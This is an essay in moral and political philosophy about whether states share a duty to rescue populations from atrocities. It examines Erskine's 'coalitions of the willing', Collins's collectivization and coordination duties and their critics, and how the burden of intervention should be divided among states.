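The argument is consistent with the principle that "ought" implies "can", because it never requires a state to do more than its own part. Erskine takes the first premise as a starting point, since heads of government have endorsed something like it. The moral conclusion depends mostly on the sixth premise, which she draws from Held.

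The sixth premise can be defended by looking at what each state can do. Suppose two hikers find a third with a broken leg, and neither can carry him down the mountain alone. Each can say to the other, "You take his legs." Saying it takes almost no effort and may save a life, so a hiker who kept quiet because one person can't carry a stretcher would have no excuse. A state is in the same position if it can make a rescue much more likely without taking on an unbearable burden. This defence is better than appealing to the rule that anyone with a duty to reach a goal must take the steps that lead there, because no single state has a duty to reach this goal. It is also better than arguing that otherwise nobody would be responsible, because List's warning is that we cannot infer a duty from our dislike of its absence.

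The proviso about cost appears only in a note, where Erskine credits an anonymous reviewer with stressing it and leaves the meaning of "unacceptably high" for future work. This gap matters much more for the second half of her conclusion than for the first. Almost any government can easily manage a month of diplomacy, but sending soldiers who may die is a much heavier burden, and how heavy depends partly on how many other states join. If a rescue takes 20,000 troops, ten states can each send 2,000, but if only four join, each must send 5,000. A state could therefore have a clear duty to help form the coalition but then find that, because so few have joined, the cost of taking part is too high.

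The argument also doesn't specify how many states must contribute. Suppose thirty states are able to help and five would be enough. Taken literally, the conclusion implies that all thirty have a duty to contribute, even if twenty-five of them would only get in the way. It seems more sensible to ask all thirty to offer help and then release those that turn out not to be needed.

Erskine applies the argument to Libya. If there was just cause for intervention in 2011, she thinks, the coalition's members had a moral duty to act as they did, apart from their duty under the UN Charter to carry out Security Council decisions. If the Council had passed no resolution, a state able to succeed alone would have had to intervene. Few states could have done that, so more plausibly several governments would each have had to help organise a joint response.

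### Why sharing adds to each state's responsibility

Erskine argues that a state has more responsibility when it can act with others, because what we can expect of an agent depends on what it can do, and a state can do more with partners than alone. She calls this magnified responsibility. People often assume instead that responsibility shrinks when several agents share it, so that if a rescue takes ten states, each has a tenth of the duty and deserves a tenth of the blame if no rescue happens.

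A state that can do nothing for a population by itself has no duty to rescue it, but with nine willing partners it has a duty to do its part. Its responsibility is then greater than it would be without partners, though not necessarily greater than that of a state that could have carried out the whole rescue alone. Having partners widens the range of things we can expect the state to do. Erskine treats the fair division of the burden as a separate question.

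She is still right not to divide the blame into tenths, at least when a rescue needs everybody. In Held's street example, any one of the three could have ensured the man's death by refusing to lift, so giving each a third of the blame would understate their responsibility.

Erskine extends these higher expectations to states that have not joined a coalition. If only coalition members had the extra responsibility, a government could limit its duties by staying out. She therefore says that when no one responds to a crisis, we should blame those who caused the harm, those who could have responded but did not, and those who failed to help create a group that could have acted.

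The point about incentives does not prove this by itself. People can avoid the duties of a parent by not having children, but nobody concludes that childless people already have those duties. The better reason is that a state that could join a coalition tomorrow by making a few phone calls can do nearly as much for the population as a state that joined yesterday. It would therefore be odd if one had a demanding duty and the other had none.

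### Collins's collectivization duties

Stephanie Collins had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). She and Erskine seem to have reached it independently, since Erskine thanks a colleague for pointing out their common themes. Collins considers cases where only an organised group could perform some good action and no such group exists. Individuals cannot have a duty to perform the action, because they are unable to. But they can have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can, which she calls collectivization duties. Once the group exists, it has the duty to perform the action.

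The two accounts differ on that last step. Collins thinks the duty to rescue passes to the new group. Erskine thinks it cannot, because a coalition of the willing is not a moral agent, so each state needs a further duty to take part. Suppose five states form a coalition and meet every week for two months without acting. If the coalition's procedure for deciding is good enough, Collins can say that the coalition has failed. She would add that its members have duties as members, which *The Tripartite Model* describes as duties to act from within their roles so that the group does what it should. Erskine would say that five governments have failed. The accounts therefore differ about whom to blame afterwards, but in practice a foreign minister has almost the same duties under both. She must press the other states to act and offer whatever her own country can contribute.

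In her 2019 book *Group Duties*, Collins broadens the idea by replacing the duty to form a group with a coordination duty. This requires each agent to adjust its actions to those of the others, so that together they bring about the outcome or form a group that can. On this account, Ban Ki-moon's remark that the international community must end the bloodshed in Syria means that each state must act in response to the others with the aim of peace there. This version handles surplus helpers better than Erskine's conclusion does, because a state following it helps when too few others are helping and holds back when enough are.

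Kahn (2018), in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics*, applies collectivization duties to injustices that many people sustain through their ordinary behaviour, such as those that colonial rule left behind. She judges people by whether they take steps, in response to others, towards forming a group that could end the injustice. She does not blame them for contributing to it when they could not reasonably have avoided doing so. We can judge states that try and fail to build a coalition in a similar way, by whether the government made a serious attempt, which we can often find out from the diplomatic record.

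### If nobody is willing

The weakest point in Erskine's argument is its reliance on the willingness of other states. Joint purposive action requires willing members, and Erskine says we should expect less of an agent when the others around it are unwilling to cooperate. Suppose a rescue needs five states and none wants to take part. Each can say that no coalition was possible because the other four were unwilling. If that is a good excuse, all five have it, and nobody is to blame for the deaths. The gap Erskine set out to close would then reopen in the cases that matter most, since unwillingness is usually why coalitions fail to form.

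The unwillingness of others is sometimes a valid excuse, so we cannot solve this problem by always rejecting it. In Schmid's version of Held's subway case, one passenger calls the police and asks aloud whether anyone will help her stop the attack, but the others avoid her eyes. Intervening alone would be dangerous, so she does not, and the victim suffers further harm before the police arrive. Schmid concludes that this passenger is not to blame at all, and this seems correct.

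*Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) explains the difference between this passenger and the five reluctant states. Nobody can excuse a failure to do their duty by saying they did not want to do it. Other people's unwillingness can excuse you from your part in a joint task, but only if you were willing to do your part had they done theirs, so people who are all unwilling cannot excuse one another. Schmid's passenger meets this condition, but none of the five states does.

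The test fits what Erskine says elsewhere. In a note on Held's street example, she writes that a pedestrian who had been ready to go along with the others would bear less responsibility, even if the others refused to compromise and the man died. She adds that this matters when the remaining people were too few to save him. She expects less of an agent whose fellows are unwilling, and does not say that the agent must itself be willing, but she could add that condition without changing the rest of her argument.

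The test leaves a second difficulty. Suppose two governments could stop a massacre together, but either acting alone would achieve nothing. Each values a successful rescue at 10 and puts the burden of sending its troops at 4. If *p* is the chance that the other government sends troops, each should expect to gain from sending its own only if 10*p* is greater than 4, so *p* must be above 0.4. Each privately estimates *p* at 0.3, so both stay at home. If each had known that the other would go, both would have gone and been better off by 6.

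Both governments pass the test, since each would have done its part if the other had. Yet people died because neither told the other it was willing. The test leaves out a duty that Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, assigns to individuals, which is to signal that they are willing to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. In the example, signaling takes almost no effort. Once one government says, "We will send troops if you do", the other has little reason to put the chance as low as 0.3.

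Collins also distinguishes two ways of reasoning, which *The Tripartite Model* assigns to different kinds of group. Members of a mere collection ask what each of them should do, given what the others will probably do, as the two governments did. Members of what she calls a coalition, who share a goal, have to reason as a "we", which roughly means asking what they should do together and then each doing their part. Two governments that reasoned this way would compare sending both forces with sending neither, and would send both. Collins expects her coordination duties to produce good results more often among people who share a goal. That gives governments another reason to commit publicly to stopping an atrocity before anyone has agreed how to do it.

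Putting these points together gives the following verdicts on a state whose contribution a rescue needs.

| The state | The other states it needs | Does it have an excuse for not taking part? | What duty remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Willing | No | To join |
| Unwilling | Unwilling | No | To become willing, and to say so |
| Willing if they are | Unwilling | Yes | To make an offer and try to persuade them |
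| Willing if they are | Also willing, but silent | Not if it kept silent too | To signal its willingness |

The excuse applies only when the reluctant states are necessary. If five states are enough and a sixth refuses, the other five can still succeed, so their duties stay the same.

It is hard to say how much a willing state must do to persuade the others. Their reluctance limits what it can do, but it can try to change their minds. It can send envoys, share intelligence, offer to pay for transport or take on the riskier tasks, and give up some of what it wanted. Erskine criticizes the three strangers because each insisted on their own plan. A government that will join only if its own general is in command does much the same, unless it has a serious reason to think the other generals would do harm. The duty presumably ends when the others have clearly refused for good, or when further effort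 would be too great a burden. Because many lives are at stake and diplomacy takes little effort, a single round of telephone calls is unlikely to be enough.

Governments can also fake willingness. A state may announce that it would gladly join a coalition because it is confident that none will form. Specific conditional offers make this harder. Other governments can test the promise "We will send 2,000 soldiers by June if others send 8,000" by sending the 8,000, but they cannot test a statement like "We stand ready to consider all options."

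If the state is the moral agent, as both Erskine and Collins believe, it is a weaker excuse than it sounds for leaders to say that they are willing but their parliament or voters are not. A parliament is part of how a state makes decisions, so when it votes against a rescue, the state itself is unwilling. The prime minister who argued for the rescue may have nothing to answer for personally, but the state does, just as a company does when its board overrules a conscientious director.

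With these additions, the argument requires only that enough governments could take part if they chose to, not that any already want to. This condition is much easier to meet, but it makes the duty less definite. An unwilling state among other unwilling states does wrong, yet nobody can say exactly which rescue it prevented, since the others might not have acted even if it had changed its mind. We can therefore blame it more confidently for failing to offer help or to try than for the deaths themselves.

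### Erskine's later versions

Erskine published three later chapters titled *‘Coalitions of the Willing’ and the Shared Responsibility to Protect*, in 2015, 2019 and 2020, and their summaries state the same conclusion. The 2015 chapter stresses that we should recalibrate what we expect of states both when they take part in a joint effort and when they are "in a position to participate" in one. Erskine presents this as groundwork for deciding how to distribute responsibility among them. The 2019 chapter describes the duty to help set up a coalition, and the 2020 chapter adds the duty to take part in it afterwards, which the 2014 article already included.

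Her vocabulary changed more. In a 2022 commentary on Australian foreign policy, Erskine writes of "coalitions of the obligated", a term she had coined earlier for responses to mass atrocity. She argues that Australia cannot halt a pandemic or significantly slow climate change by itself, but where intergovernmental organisations cannot respond effectively, it has a duty to help create informal groups of states that can, and to act as part of them. The new term partly addresses the problem of unwillingness because it defines members by what they owe. A government that refuses to join is then failing to do its part, rather than simply not being a member, as it would be with a coalition of the willing.

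## Could states that have not organised share a single duty?

Erskine and Collins both think a group that has not organised cannot have a duty, so they replace the shared duty to rescue with a smaller duty for each state. Several philosophers argue instead that states can owe a rescue together before they form a coalition, since the states already exist and lack only organisation.

If twenty people surround a house, none of them surrounds it alone, and no separate entity made up of them surrounds it either. Philosophers call the claim that they surround the house non-distributive, because it is true of the people together but not of each one. On the rival view, "these states ought to stop the massacre" can be true in the same way, with the states jointly holding a single duty.

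### Collins's three kinds of group

Collins's book *Group Duties* is the main target of this rival view. She sorts all groups into three kinds.

| | Combination | "Coalition" in Collins's sense | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What unites the members | Nothing in particular | A goal that each openly holds, and a readiness to respond to the others in pursuing it | A procedure for deciding as a group, which the members are committed to following |
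| Collins's example | The international community | Democracy-promoting states | The United Kingdom |
| Can the group have a duty? | No | No | Yes |
| What do members have instead, or as well? | Coordination duties | Coordination duties | Membership duties |

The members of a "coalition" in her sense need never have met. By her definition, Isaac Newton and Stephen Hawking belong to one coalition, because both had the goal of scientific discovery and were disposed to work with others who shared it. A coalition of the willing is different, and a working one can be a collective, as she argued in her 2014 reply to Erskine.

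The members of a coalition in Collins's sense must all want the same thing. If New Zealand wants democracy in New Zealand and Australia wants democracy in Australia, they have different goals, but states that want democracy to spread share one. If five neighbours of a country at war each want to keep refugees out of their own territory, they are a mere combination. If all five openly want the killing to stop and are ready to work together to stop it, they are a coalition. Once they meet and treat the results of their talks as settling what they will do, they become a collective.

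### Why Collins thinks a duty needs a decision-maker

Unlike the report's original puzzle, Collins's argument does not rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can". She accepts that unorganised groups can have abilities. Five strangers on a beach, for example, may well be able to save a swimmer. In *Precis of Group Duties* (2020) she calls the long debate about whether such groups have abilities a red herring. Her argument is about decisions, and runs roughly as follows.

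1. Anything that can have duties must be able to fulfil at least one duty, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. Acting for those reasons involves making a decision.
3. A group with no procedure for deciding cannot make decisions.
4. Such a group therefore cannot have duties.

The first two steps are meant to explain why most adults have duties and dogs do not. A trainer can teach a dog to be reliably gentle, but it does this for treats or approval. Collins also separates fulfilling a duty from merely doing what it requires. If she throws out an arm by reflex and stops a friend from stepping in front of a bus, she does what duty requires without fulfilling a duty, because she made no decision. She can still have had the duty, since she can decide to do the right thing on other occasions.

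Collins thinks it is a mistake to say that an unorganised group has a duty, but that a charitable listener should take the claim to mean that each member has a coordination duty. This duty applies where no other group is better placed to act. If the members need to organise first, it is the collectivization duty of her earlier work. If they can succeed by watching and adjusting to each other, she calls it a responsiveness duty. A member needs to signal its willingness only if the burden of doing so is reasonable.

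### Two missions and two ways of reasoning

Collins thinks that members of a combination should use "I-reasoning", which starts from the question "What should I do, given what the others will do?" Her critics often appeal to "we-reasoning", which starts from "What should we do?"

Two states can each join one of two missions. Mission A would protect a besieged city, and mission B would escort food convoys. Neither mission works without both states. Each state values A at 2 and B at 1, and gets nothing if they join different missions.

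| | State 2 joins A | State 2 joins B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 joins A | 2 each | 0 each |
| State 1 joins B | 0 each | 1 each |

If State 1 reasons as an "I", and *p* is the chance that State 2 joins A, State 1 can expect 2*p* from joining A and 1 − *p* from joining B. It should join A only if *p* is more than one third. To estimate *p*, it has to work out what State 2 expects it to do, but State 2 faces the same problem. If each expects the other to join B, both join B, and neither can do better by switching alone. A state that reasons this way should therefore join the coalition it expects the other to join, but it cannot work out which one to expect.

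Now suppose each state asks, "What should we do?" The best of the four possible combinations is for both to join A, so each does its part by joining A.

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. In Collins's version, Ben and Laura see a swimmer in trouble and cannot talk to each other. They have the best chance of saving the swimmer if both attempt the rescue, and a decent chance if both work on calling the emergency services, since one has a phone and the other knows the number. If they choose differently, the swimmer drowns. The game matters because critics have used it to argue that the two states, or Ben and Laura, share a duty. It is not much use as advice to governments, since two foreign ministers could settle the choice between A and B in one call.

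In a 2020 symposium on Collins's book in the *Journal of Social Ontology*, Olle Blomberg argued that people on a beach can share a duty to rescue a swimmer even though they have no procedure for deciding. He thinks they can because "you ought to rescue the swimmer", said to all of them, can guide each person's thinking about what they should do together. On his view they need only be capable of we-reasoning, so people who never bother to think that way still have the duty. He also thinks Collins needs the shared duty to explain why Ben and Laura should each attempt the rescue.

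Collins proposes an alternative called coalition-reasoning, in which members of a group with an open common goal may presume that the others will do their part in the best joint plan, and each should then do its own. Blomberg objected that a common goal gives no evidence that the other person will choose the best plan over a merely good one. In her response to critics of *Group Duties*, Collins answered that the members also share a belief about which plan is best, and that relying on this belief is no more arbitrary than Blomberg's shift to the group's point of view.

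Blomberg seems right that a shared belief is not enough. Suppose the two states have worked together twice before and chose food convoys both times. Each may believe that A is better, know that the other believes it too, and still expect the other to choose B out of habit. Something has to entitle them to set that expectation aside. But we-reasoning needs a similar assumption, because a state that asks what "we" should do and joins A alone achieves nothing. The game therefore shows that I-reasoning is incomplete, but not that the missing piece is a duty that belongs to the group.

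Collins also replies that she could work out what her dog ought to do from the dog's point of view, but this would not give the dog a duty. The comparison is a little unfair, since everyone on the beach, unlike the dog, can reason about the group and act on the result. Her better point is that a group duty is not needed to explain each person's duty. Saving the swimmer matters a great deal and the people on the beach can do it together, which already gives each of them a reason to do their part.

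### The human chain

Gunnar Björnsson argues in *Group duties without decision-making procedures* that a group can have a duty without having a procedure for making decisions. In his main example, a swimmer is in trouble in an offshore current. One stranger on the beach wades out, others follow, and each coordinates with the people on either side until they form a human chain. They save the swimmer without ever committing to a decision-making procedure.

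Björnsson thinks this leaves Collins with a dilemma about the word "decision". In a weak sense of the word, the chain made decisions, because its members' actions tracked the reasons for the rescue. In a strong sense, one can act for the right reasons without making a decision. His example is Fara, who is destitute and finds that a stranger has left a wallet on the seat beside her. Keeping it never crosses her mind, and she goes to great lengths to return it. She deserves credit for not taking the money, although she never decided not to.

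Collins replies that Fara probably made decisions earlier in life that shaped her character, and that if she never did, we may admire her but should not give her moral praise. Collins also denies that the chain decided anything. A decision guides what its maker does next and fits with its maker's other beliefs and intentions, but the chain has no beliefs or intentions beyond those of the people in it.

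Björnsson also points out how easily strangers can become a group that can make decisions. Once one suggests a plan and the others agree, they have a procedure for deciding. He asks why they must do this before they can have a duty. Speed cannot be the reason, because some parliamentary procedures take years and strangers can agree in seconds. Similarly, thirty governments with embassies in each other's capitals might agree on a joint mission faster than one of them could get its own legislature to approve sending troops.

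Collins answers that the test is a standing ability to decide, however slowly. This is easier to accept if we ask who should act on the duty in the meantime. A parliament that takes a year to decide is still the body that must decide. Until the thirty governments agree, there are thirty separate deliberations, and anyone who wants a rescue has to persuade each government. That gives Collins a reason to care about organisation, but the reason concerns who can use a duty as guidance. It will not persuade someone who thinks a duty can exist before anyone is in a position to act on it.

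Björnsson also objects that Collins's account readmits group duties. She reinterprets "the people on the beach have a duty to save the swimmer" as a claim about each person's coordination duties. But then the sentence is true whenever they have those duties, and it seems odd to insist that the group has no duty in the sense the speaker intended. These duties also depend on facts about the group, such as what its members can achieve together.

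Collins replies that her reinterpretation rejects the speaker's intended meaning, which removes the contradiction. Similarly, an astronomer who explains a sunrise by the Earth's rotation is not admitting that the sun goes round the Earth. Still, the two positions are now close. Björnsson allows that basic duties may belong only to proper moral agents, and that a group's duties derive from what morality requires of its members. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether "group duty" is a good name for facts that both accept.

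The disagreement is partly one of substance, because Björnsson's test sometimes gives different results. On his account, a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and the members would ensure it, in the normal way, if they all cared as much as morality demands. His example is a small ferry that would capsize if many passengers moved sideways together. The passengers, who are tired and sitting quietly, have a duty not to capsize it, although none of them needs to do anything to coordinate. States can be in the same position. If one neighbour of a country at war closes its border, refugees can leave by another route, but if all the neighbours close theirs, the refugees are trapped. It makes sense to say that the neighbours together must not do this, even while all the borders are open and the governments have nothing to negotiate. Collins says that her account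 covers the ferry too, because the passengers can meet a duty to affect one another's surroundings in the right way by sitting still.

### What the members know

Anne Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, thinks Collins looks in the wrong place. She describes a horse ride with two friends, Jane and Alice, in which Jane fell and was badly hurt. Alice held the horses, Schwenkenbecher went to Jane and called an ambulance, and a passing cyclist later helped the paramedics carry the stretcher.

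On Schwenkenbecher's reading of Collins, whether the two uninjured riders had a duty as a group to help Jane depends on how they divided the work. If one said, "You take care of the horses while I attend to Jane", they were a collective and had that duty. If they did the same things after a glance, they were only a coalition in Collins's sense, and nobody had the duty to help Jane, only duties to coordinate. Schwenkenbecher finds it hard to believe that a few words could make this difference. She thinks the riders had a joint obligation either way, because each had reason to see the joint response as the best one available and to take steps towards it.

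Collins answers that talking is not enough, because people form a collective only if they are committed to a procedure, have some input into it and can act on the group's behalf. The riders had probably met these conditions before the accident, since they had been choosing their route and speed together. This deals with the example but not the worry behind it, because on her account a small change in how people relate to each other must still, at some point, create a new holder of duties.

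Schwenkenbecher asks what people are obliged to do given what they know or can know, so on her approach whether states share a duty depends heavily on information. Suppose one government has intercepted orders for a massacre and nobody else could have learned of them. The other governments would have no reason yet to consider a joint rescue, so they would not share a duty to carry one out. The first government would help create that shared duty by passing on the intercepts. This seems a sensible result, provided that the first government has a duty of its own to pass them on. Governments also could not escape the shared duty by refusing to look, because it depends on what they can know as well as what they do know.

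Her approach offers less guidance on large groups in which nobody can be sure what the others will do, and she acknowledges that cooperation outside organisations is difficult because of this uncertainty. A government may be well informed about a massacre but not know whether anyone else will help to stop it.

### Everyone in the world, or nobody in particular

Bill Wringe extends the idea to humanity as a whole, arguing that some obligations fall on all of us together. One objection is that humanity is not an agent, and only agents can do things. Wringe rejects this objection in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* and develops the point in the later *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'* (2020). The objection relies on a version of "ought implies can" that allows only single agents to be able to do things. But "they can surround the house" may be true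 of a group even when no member can do it alone and the group has no organisation. If "can" applies to unorganised groups in this way, "ought" may too.

This is a good answer to the original puzzle's argument that unorganised states have no duty because they have no ability. It does not answer Collins, who grants the ability but denies the duty for a different reason. She instead disputes Wringe's further claim, in *Collective Obligations*, that the obligations of groups can explain those of individuals.

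Holly Lawford-Smith, by contrast, thinks that assigning duties to groups such as humanity is mistaken and unhelpful, because it demands action from something that cannot act and does not tell any member what to do. Suppose you and two friends find a broken-down car that needs three people to push it, but your friends dislike the driver and sit down by the road. "The three of you ought to push" does not imply that you should push by yourself. At most, you should push if they will.

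She accepts that giving a duty to a group can be harmless shorthand when everybody's contribution is needed, as when a supermarket will drop plastic bags only if no customer complains. It can also be harmless when each contribution does some good, as with donations for mosquito nets. Military rescue usually fits neither case, since some states could stay out without harm and a single state's troops may achieve nothing.

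Lawford-Smith thinks her opponents' strongest case is one in which people respond to each other so reliably that they need no organisation. She imagines prisoners in a labour camp who are all prepared to die for each other's freedom. One act of defiance would set off an uprising, though they have never been able to plan it. She suggests that their shared norms may already amount to organisation. She prefers to answer that each prisoner is individually responsive, so we can explain everything by what each of them should do. She recommends making people more responsive and building groups that can act.

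She accepts that, on her view, if many people could have prevented a death together, we may regret the suffering but may not call it avoidable, since no agent had control over it. This seems stricter than her view requires. She holds that each person has a duty to signal willingness, persuade others and help start a joint effort. If the victim would have lived had everyone done so, the death was avoidable in an ordinary sense, and we can say this without supposing the group was an agent.

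### When every state has an excuse

The rival views imply much the same course of action for a foreign ministry before a rescue fails, but they differ more once it has failed and every government can excuse itself.

Suppose a rescue needs five states and all five are determined to stay out. An offer from any one of them would change nothing. A state that was itself unwilling cannot use the others' unwillingness as an excuse, so each seems to have failed in a duty. But it is hard to say which duty to act it has broken. Björnsson put a similar case to Collins, in which three people could save a swimmer together but two would refuse whatever the third did. He thinks the third has no duty even to signal willingness. Collins replied that signalling may still be a duty if it is no burden at all, since the others would then know that the failure was theirs alone. Her account does not settle whether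 there is a duty when signalling is any burden. An offer to send troops nearly always burdens a government, if only by causing an argument at home. So perhaps none of the five broke a coordination duty.

Björnsson's test works better here. The five states would have carried out the rescue if they had all cared as much as they should have, so together they had an obligation and failed to meet it, even though no single offer would have helped.

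The test works, however, because it includes a demand on each member. Björnsson uses "caring" to mean being disposed to notice what affects the thing one cares about and to invest resources in making it go better. A state can do this by paying analysts to watch for signs of atrocity, keeping transport aircraft available and giving its diplomats authority to make offers. Collins's book deals only with duties to act, not with duties to have certain attitudes or dispositions. If she and Erskine added that each state must be ready to do its part, they could say that each of the five failed individually. Sean Aas (2015), by contrast, argues in *Distributing Collective Obligation* that an unorganised group can have an obligation if its members are each obliged to be ready to do their part and if their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act. Both views would then rely mainly on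 each state's own duty to be ready.

In a harder case, nobody does wrong. Three willing governments each make an offer, but a hostile intelligence service replaces the messages with forged refusals, and the population dies. The three did not fail in a shared obligation by Björnsson's test, because they cared as they should and their caring did not bring about the rescue. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that a kind of collective regret can be appropriate where no existing agent could have prevented the harm but people could have formed one that would have. Collins also allows that some attitudes towards unorganised groups may be fitting when blame is not. This regret might well give the three governments a special reason to help the survivors, though it would not show that they had broken a duty.

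### What a victim may demand

The strongest reason for positing a shared duty is based on the needs of the people it would help. Wringe argues that if people have a right to have certain basic needs met, somebody must owe it to them even when every institution fails. Otherwise the right would lapse when it mattered most. He concludes that the duty then falls on humanity as a whole. A similar argument would apply to people whose own government is killing them while the Security Council is deadlocked. Collins thinks the duties of individual agents can serve the same purpose as the group duty in such arguments.

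On her account, a survivor can say to each government, "You should have offered, and you should have answered the others", but can say "You should have rescued us" only to a government that could have done so alone. If one government made serious offers and the rest refused, the survivor has a complaint against the rest. On the shared view, the survivor can say "You owed us a rescue" to all of them, including the willing one.

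The view that unorganised states share a single duty is a poor guide to applying pressure. An unorganised group has no treasury or office, so any sanction against it would fall on its members, including any that tried to help. It is more effective to press a particular state to take a particular step, such as pressing a neighbouring state to open its airport or a state with transport aircraft to lend them.

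People under siege often cannot know who has aircraft or which government is holding up the others. They can still reasonably ask everyone who could help to work out a rescue together. A government cannot dismiss such an appeal just because the appeal does not name it. Collins, Björnsson and Schwenkenbecher could all agree that the government should find out what is possible and tell the others what it is prepared to do.

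## How should the burden and the blame be divided among the members?

A government that is ready to join a rescue still has to know how much help it owes. Erskine leaves the size of each state's share open, but in a note to *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* she suggests starting with the work of two political theorists, David Miller and James Pattison.

People can die when nobody has settled how responsibility is divided. *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (Miller 2007) illustrates this with studies of what happens when somebody collapses in the street. The victim is more likely to get help if there is one passer-by than if there are six. People take the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, or as a guide to how they should behave, and if the victim dies nobody in particular has to answer for it. A police officer can solve the problem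 by telling one person to call an ambulance and another to hold the victim's head. Without an officer, the bystanders need a shared norm that picks one of them out, such as that a doctor goes first. States also need such norms, because the UN can encourage its members to send troops but cannot make them do it.

### Miller's grounds for picking out a state

A state has what Miller calls remedial responsibility for a bad situation if it has a special obligation to put the situation right, which other states don't share equally. For example, if a militia is killing civilians in a small country, a state with remedial responsibility has a special obligation to help stop the killing. The 2001 article that Erskine recommends considers four grounds for assigning this obligation.

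1. **Causing the harm.** A state contributed to the crisis, perhaps innocently. It stopped buying the country's main crop, and the slump that followed brought the militia recruits.
2. **Being at fault.** A state sold weapons to the militia and knew how it would use them.
3. **Capacity.** A state has the troops, aircraft or money to stop the killing.
4. **Ties to the victims.** A state shares a religion, a language or a long history with them.

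Miller's book *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, also from 2007, adds two more grounds, having benefited from the victims' situation and outcome responsibility. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, defines outcome responsibility as having a situation to one's credit or debit, perhaps without being to blame for it. For example, a government that reasonably closes its border during an epidemic might bear outcome responsibility for stranding thousands of migrant workers.

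*The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019) highlights Miller's complaint that capacity blends how effective an agent's help would be with how much the agent would sacrifice by helping. For example, the state with the best transport aircraft may need them at home because half the country is flooded. It would be the most effective helper and also the one that suffers most by helping.

Miller does not rank the grounds. He considers all the connections between the victims and those who could help them, and asks which is strongest in each case. Dzah, in a thesis on the book, reads him as giving all six grounds equal weight and considering them together. This seems hard to do precisely, since a shared language and a shipment of rifles have no common unit, so in practice the method relies on judgement. Its advantage is that using it nearly always identifies someone to take responsibility, because even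 when nobody caused a crisis, some state will have the means to help or a tie to the victims.

Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that the method can let culprits escape responsibility. If the state that armed the militia is weak and a rich neighbour has close ties to the victims, the neighbour may bear the whole duty. The obvious reply is that whoever can help should act now and the culprit should pay for the rescue later. That would not answer Brooks's other complaint, that no international mechanism makes states help or holds culprits to account.

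Miller is not optimistic. In the human rights paper he lists four norms that already influence governments: geographical proximity, cultural similarity, historic connection and special capacity. He admits that they conflict. The country in crisis might be a former colony of one state, the neighbour of a second and the religious ally of a third, while a fourth has the only suitable army. He adds that these norms would call on some states far more often than others, and burden them much more heavily.

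### Pattison's case for effectiveness

Pattison (2010), in *Humanitarian intervention and the responsibility to protect*, asks which states or organisations should intervene when a population is in danger. He believes that a general duty to intervene already exists but is not assigned to anyone in particular, so he looks for the best way to assign it. He considers those who caused the crisis, those with ties to the victims, and a designated institution, but at least in the short term he prefers whichever intervener would be most effective.

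Part of Pattison's reason is that the alternatives work badly. If the duty falls on whoever caused the war, governments will argue for months over who that was. Ties between peoples are often too weak to support so heavy a duty, or several states have them and we still don't know which should act. Pattison sees real benefits in having a proper institution for the job, but many states would resist creating one, and a badly designed one could save fewer people than an effective state acting now. His other reason is that the duty exists to stop the killing, and choosing a worse rescuer over a better one would let more people die for the sake of a tidier rule.

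This seems right about who should go, but it doesn't follow that the same state should pay. If the most capable state has to act every time, other governments can save money by staying weak. Miller points out that present military capacity depends heavily on past policy. Switzerland, for historical and cultural reasons, has an army that can do little except defend Switzerland, and the German and Japanese constitutions limit what those countries' forces may do. He thinks these choices can be defended as matters of national self-determination, and asks whether such countries could compensate in other ways, such as by helping to rebuild after an intervention. Pattison also recognises that his rule may fail in practice, because an effective state that thinks it has done its share may refuse the next mission.

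The Broker's *Humanitarian intervention* presents a choice between a fixed order of priority, which Pattison seems to favour, and Miller's search for the strongest connection. The two views are closer than this suggests. Ties matter to Pattison too, as a means to effectiveness, because soldiers are more effective when they speak the local language and the population trusts them. Fault can also make a state less effective, since survivors may run from soldiers of the country that armed their attackers.

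### Why a duty to rescue does not fix anyone's share

Miller and Pattison mainly try to identify the right rescuer. When several states must act together, someone must also decide how much each one does. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, shows that knowing what a group ought to achieve never determines each member's share by itself. Ten guests at a birthday party may together have a claim to the whole cake, but it follows that each should get a tenth only if we add that they should divide it equally. They could instead give the hungriest guest the biggest slice, or draw lots. Schulz calls this additional premise a distributive scheme.

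Work is harder to divide than cake because its parts differ in kind. In Schulz's example, a student climate society has three members, Aisha, Betty and Carlos, and a duty to organise a protest. Each could take one of three jobs (getting permits, running a publicity campaign or painting a banner), and any of them could do any job. They could also split the jobs more finely. If Betty falls ill halfway through the banner, Carlos can finish it. Members of a coalition have the same freedom in deciding who provides infantry, aircraft, airfields, interpreters and cash.

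Schulz writes for readers who accept that a group can have a duty. *Collective Duties of Beneficence* (Igneski 2020) extends this idea even to unorganised groups. Erskine does not accept that coalitions can have duties, but she needs a scheme for dividing the burden as much as Schulz does, because the members' separate duties must add up to a rescue. For example, three governments that each send a field hospital will not stop a massacre.

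A scheme also affects whether states can be ready to do their part, as Sean Aas thinks the members of an obligated group must be. A government can't prepare if it doesn't know what its part is. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas adds that if people must organise themselves before they can act, they must also be ready to help with the organising. For states that would include agreeing on shares, so a government that refuses to discuss numbers is already failing to do this, even if it supports the cause.

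### Three states and 20,000 soldiers

Suppose that stopping the militia takes 20,000 soldiers. A large state could field 30,000, a middle state 20,000 and a small state 10,000. The large and middle states each have enough soldiers to act alone, but the population would resist an army from a single foreign country and accept one drawn from two or more. So the rescue needs a coalition, and any two of the three states could form it.

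If the states divide the force of 20,000 in proportion to their capacity, which totals 60,000 troops, each sends a third of what it has. The large state sends 10,000, the middle state 6,667 and the small state 3,333. Equal numbers would be less fair than they look, because the small state would have to send two thirds of its available troops and the large state less than a quarter.

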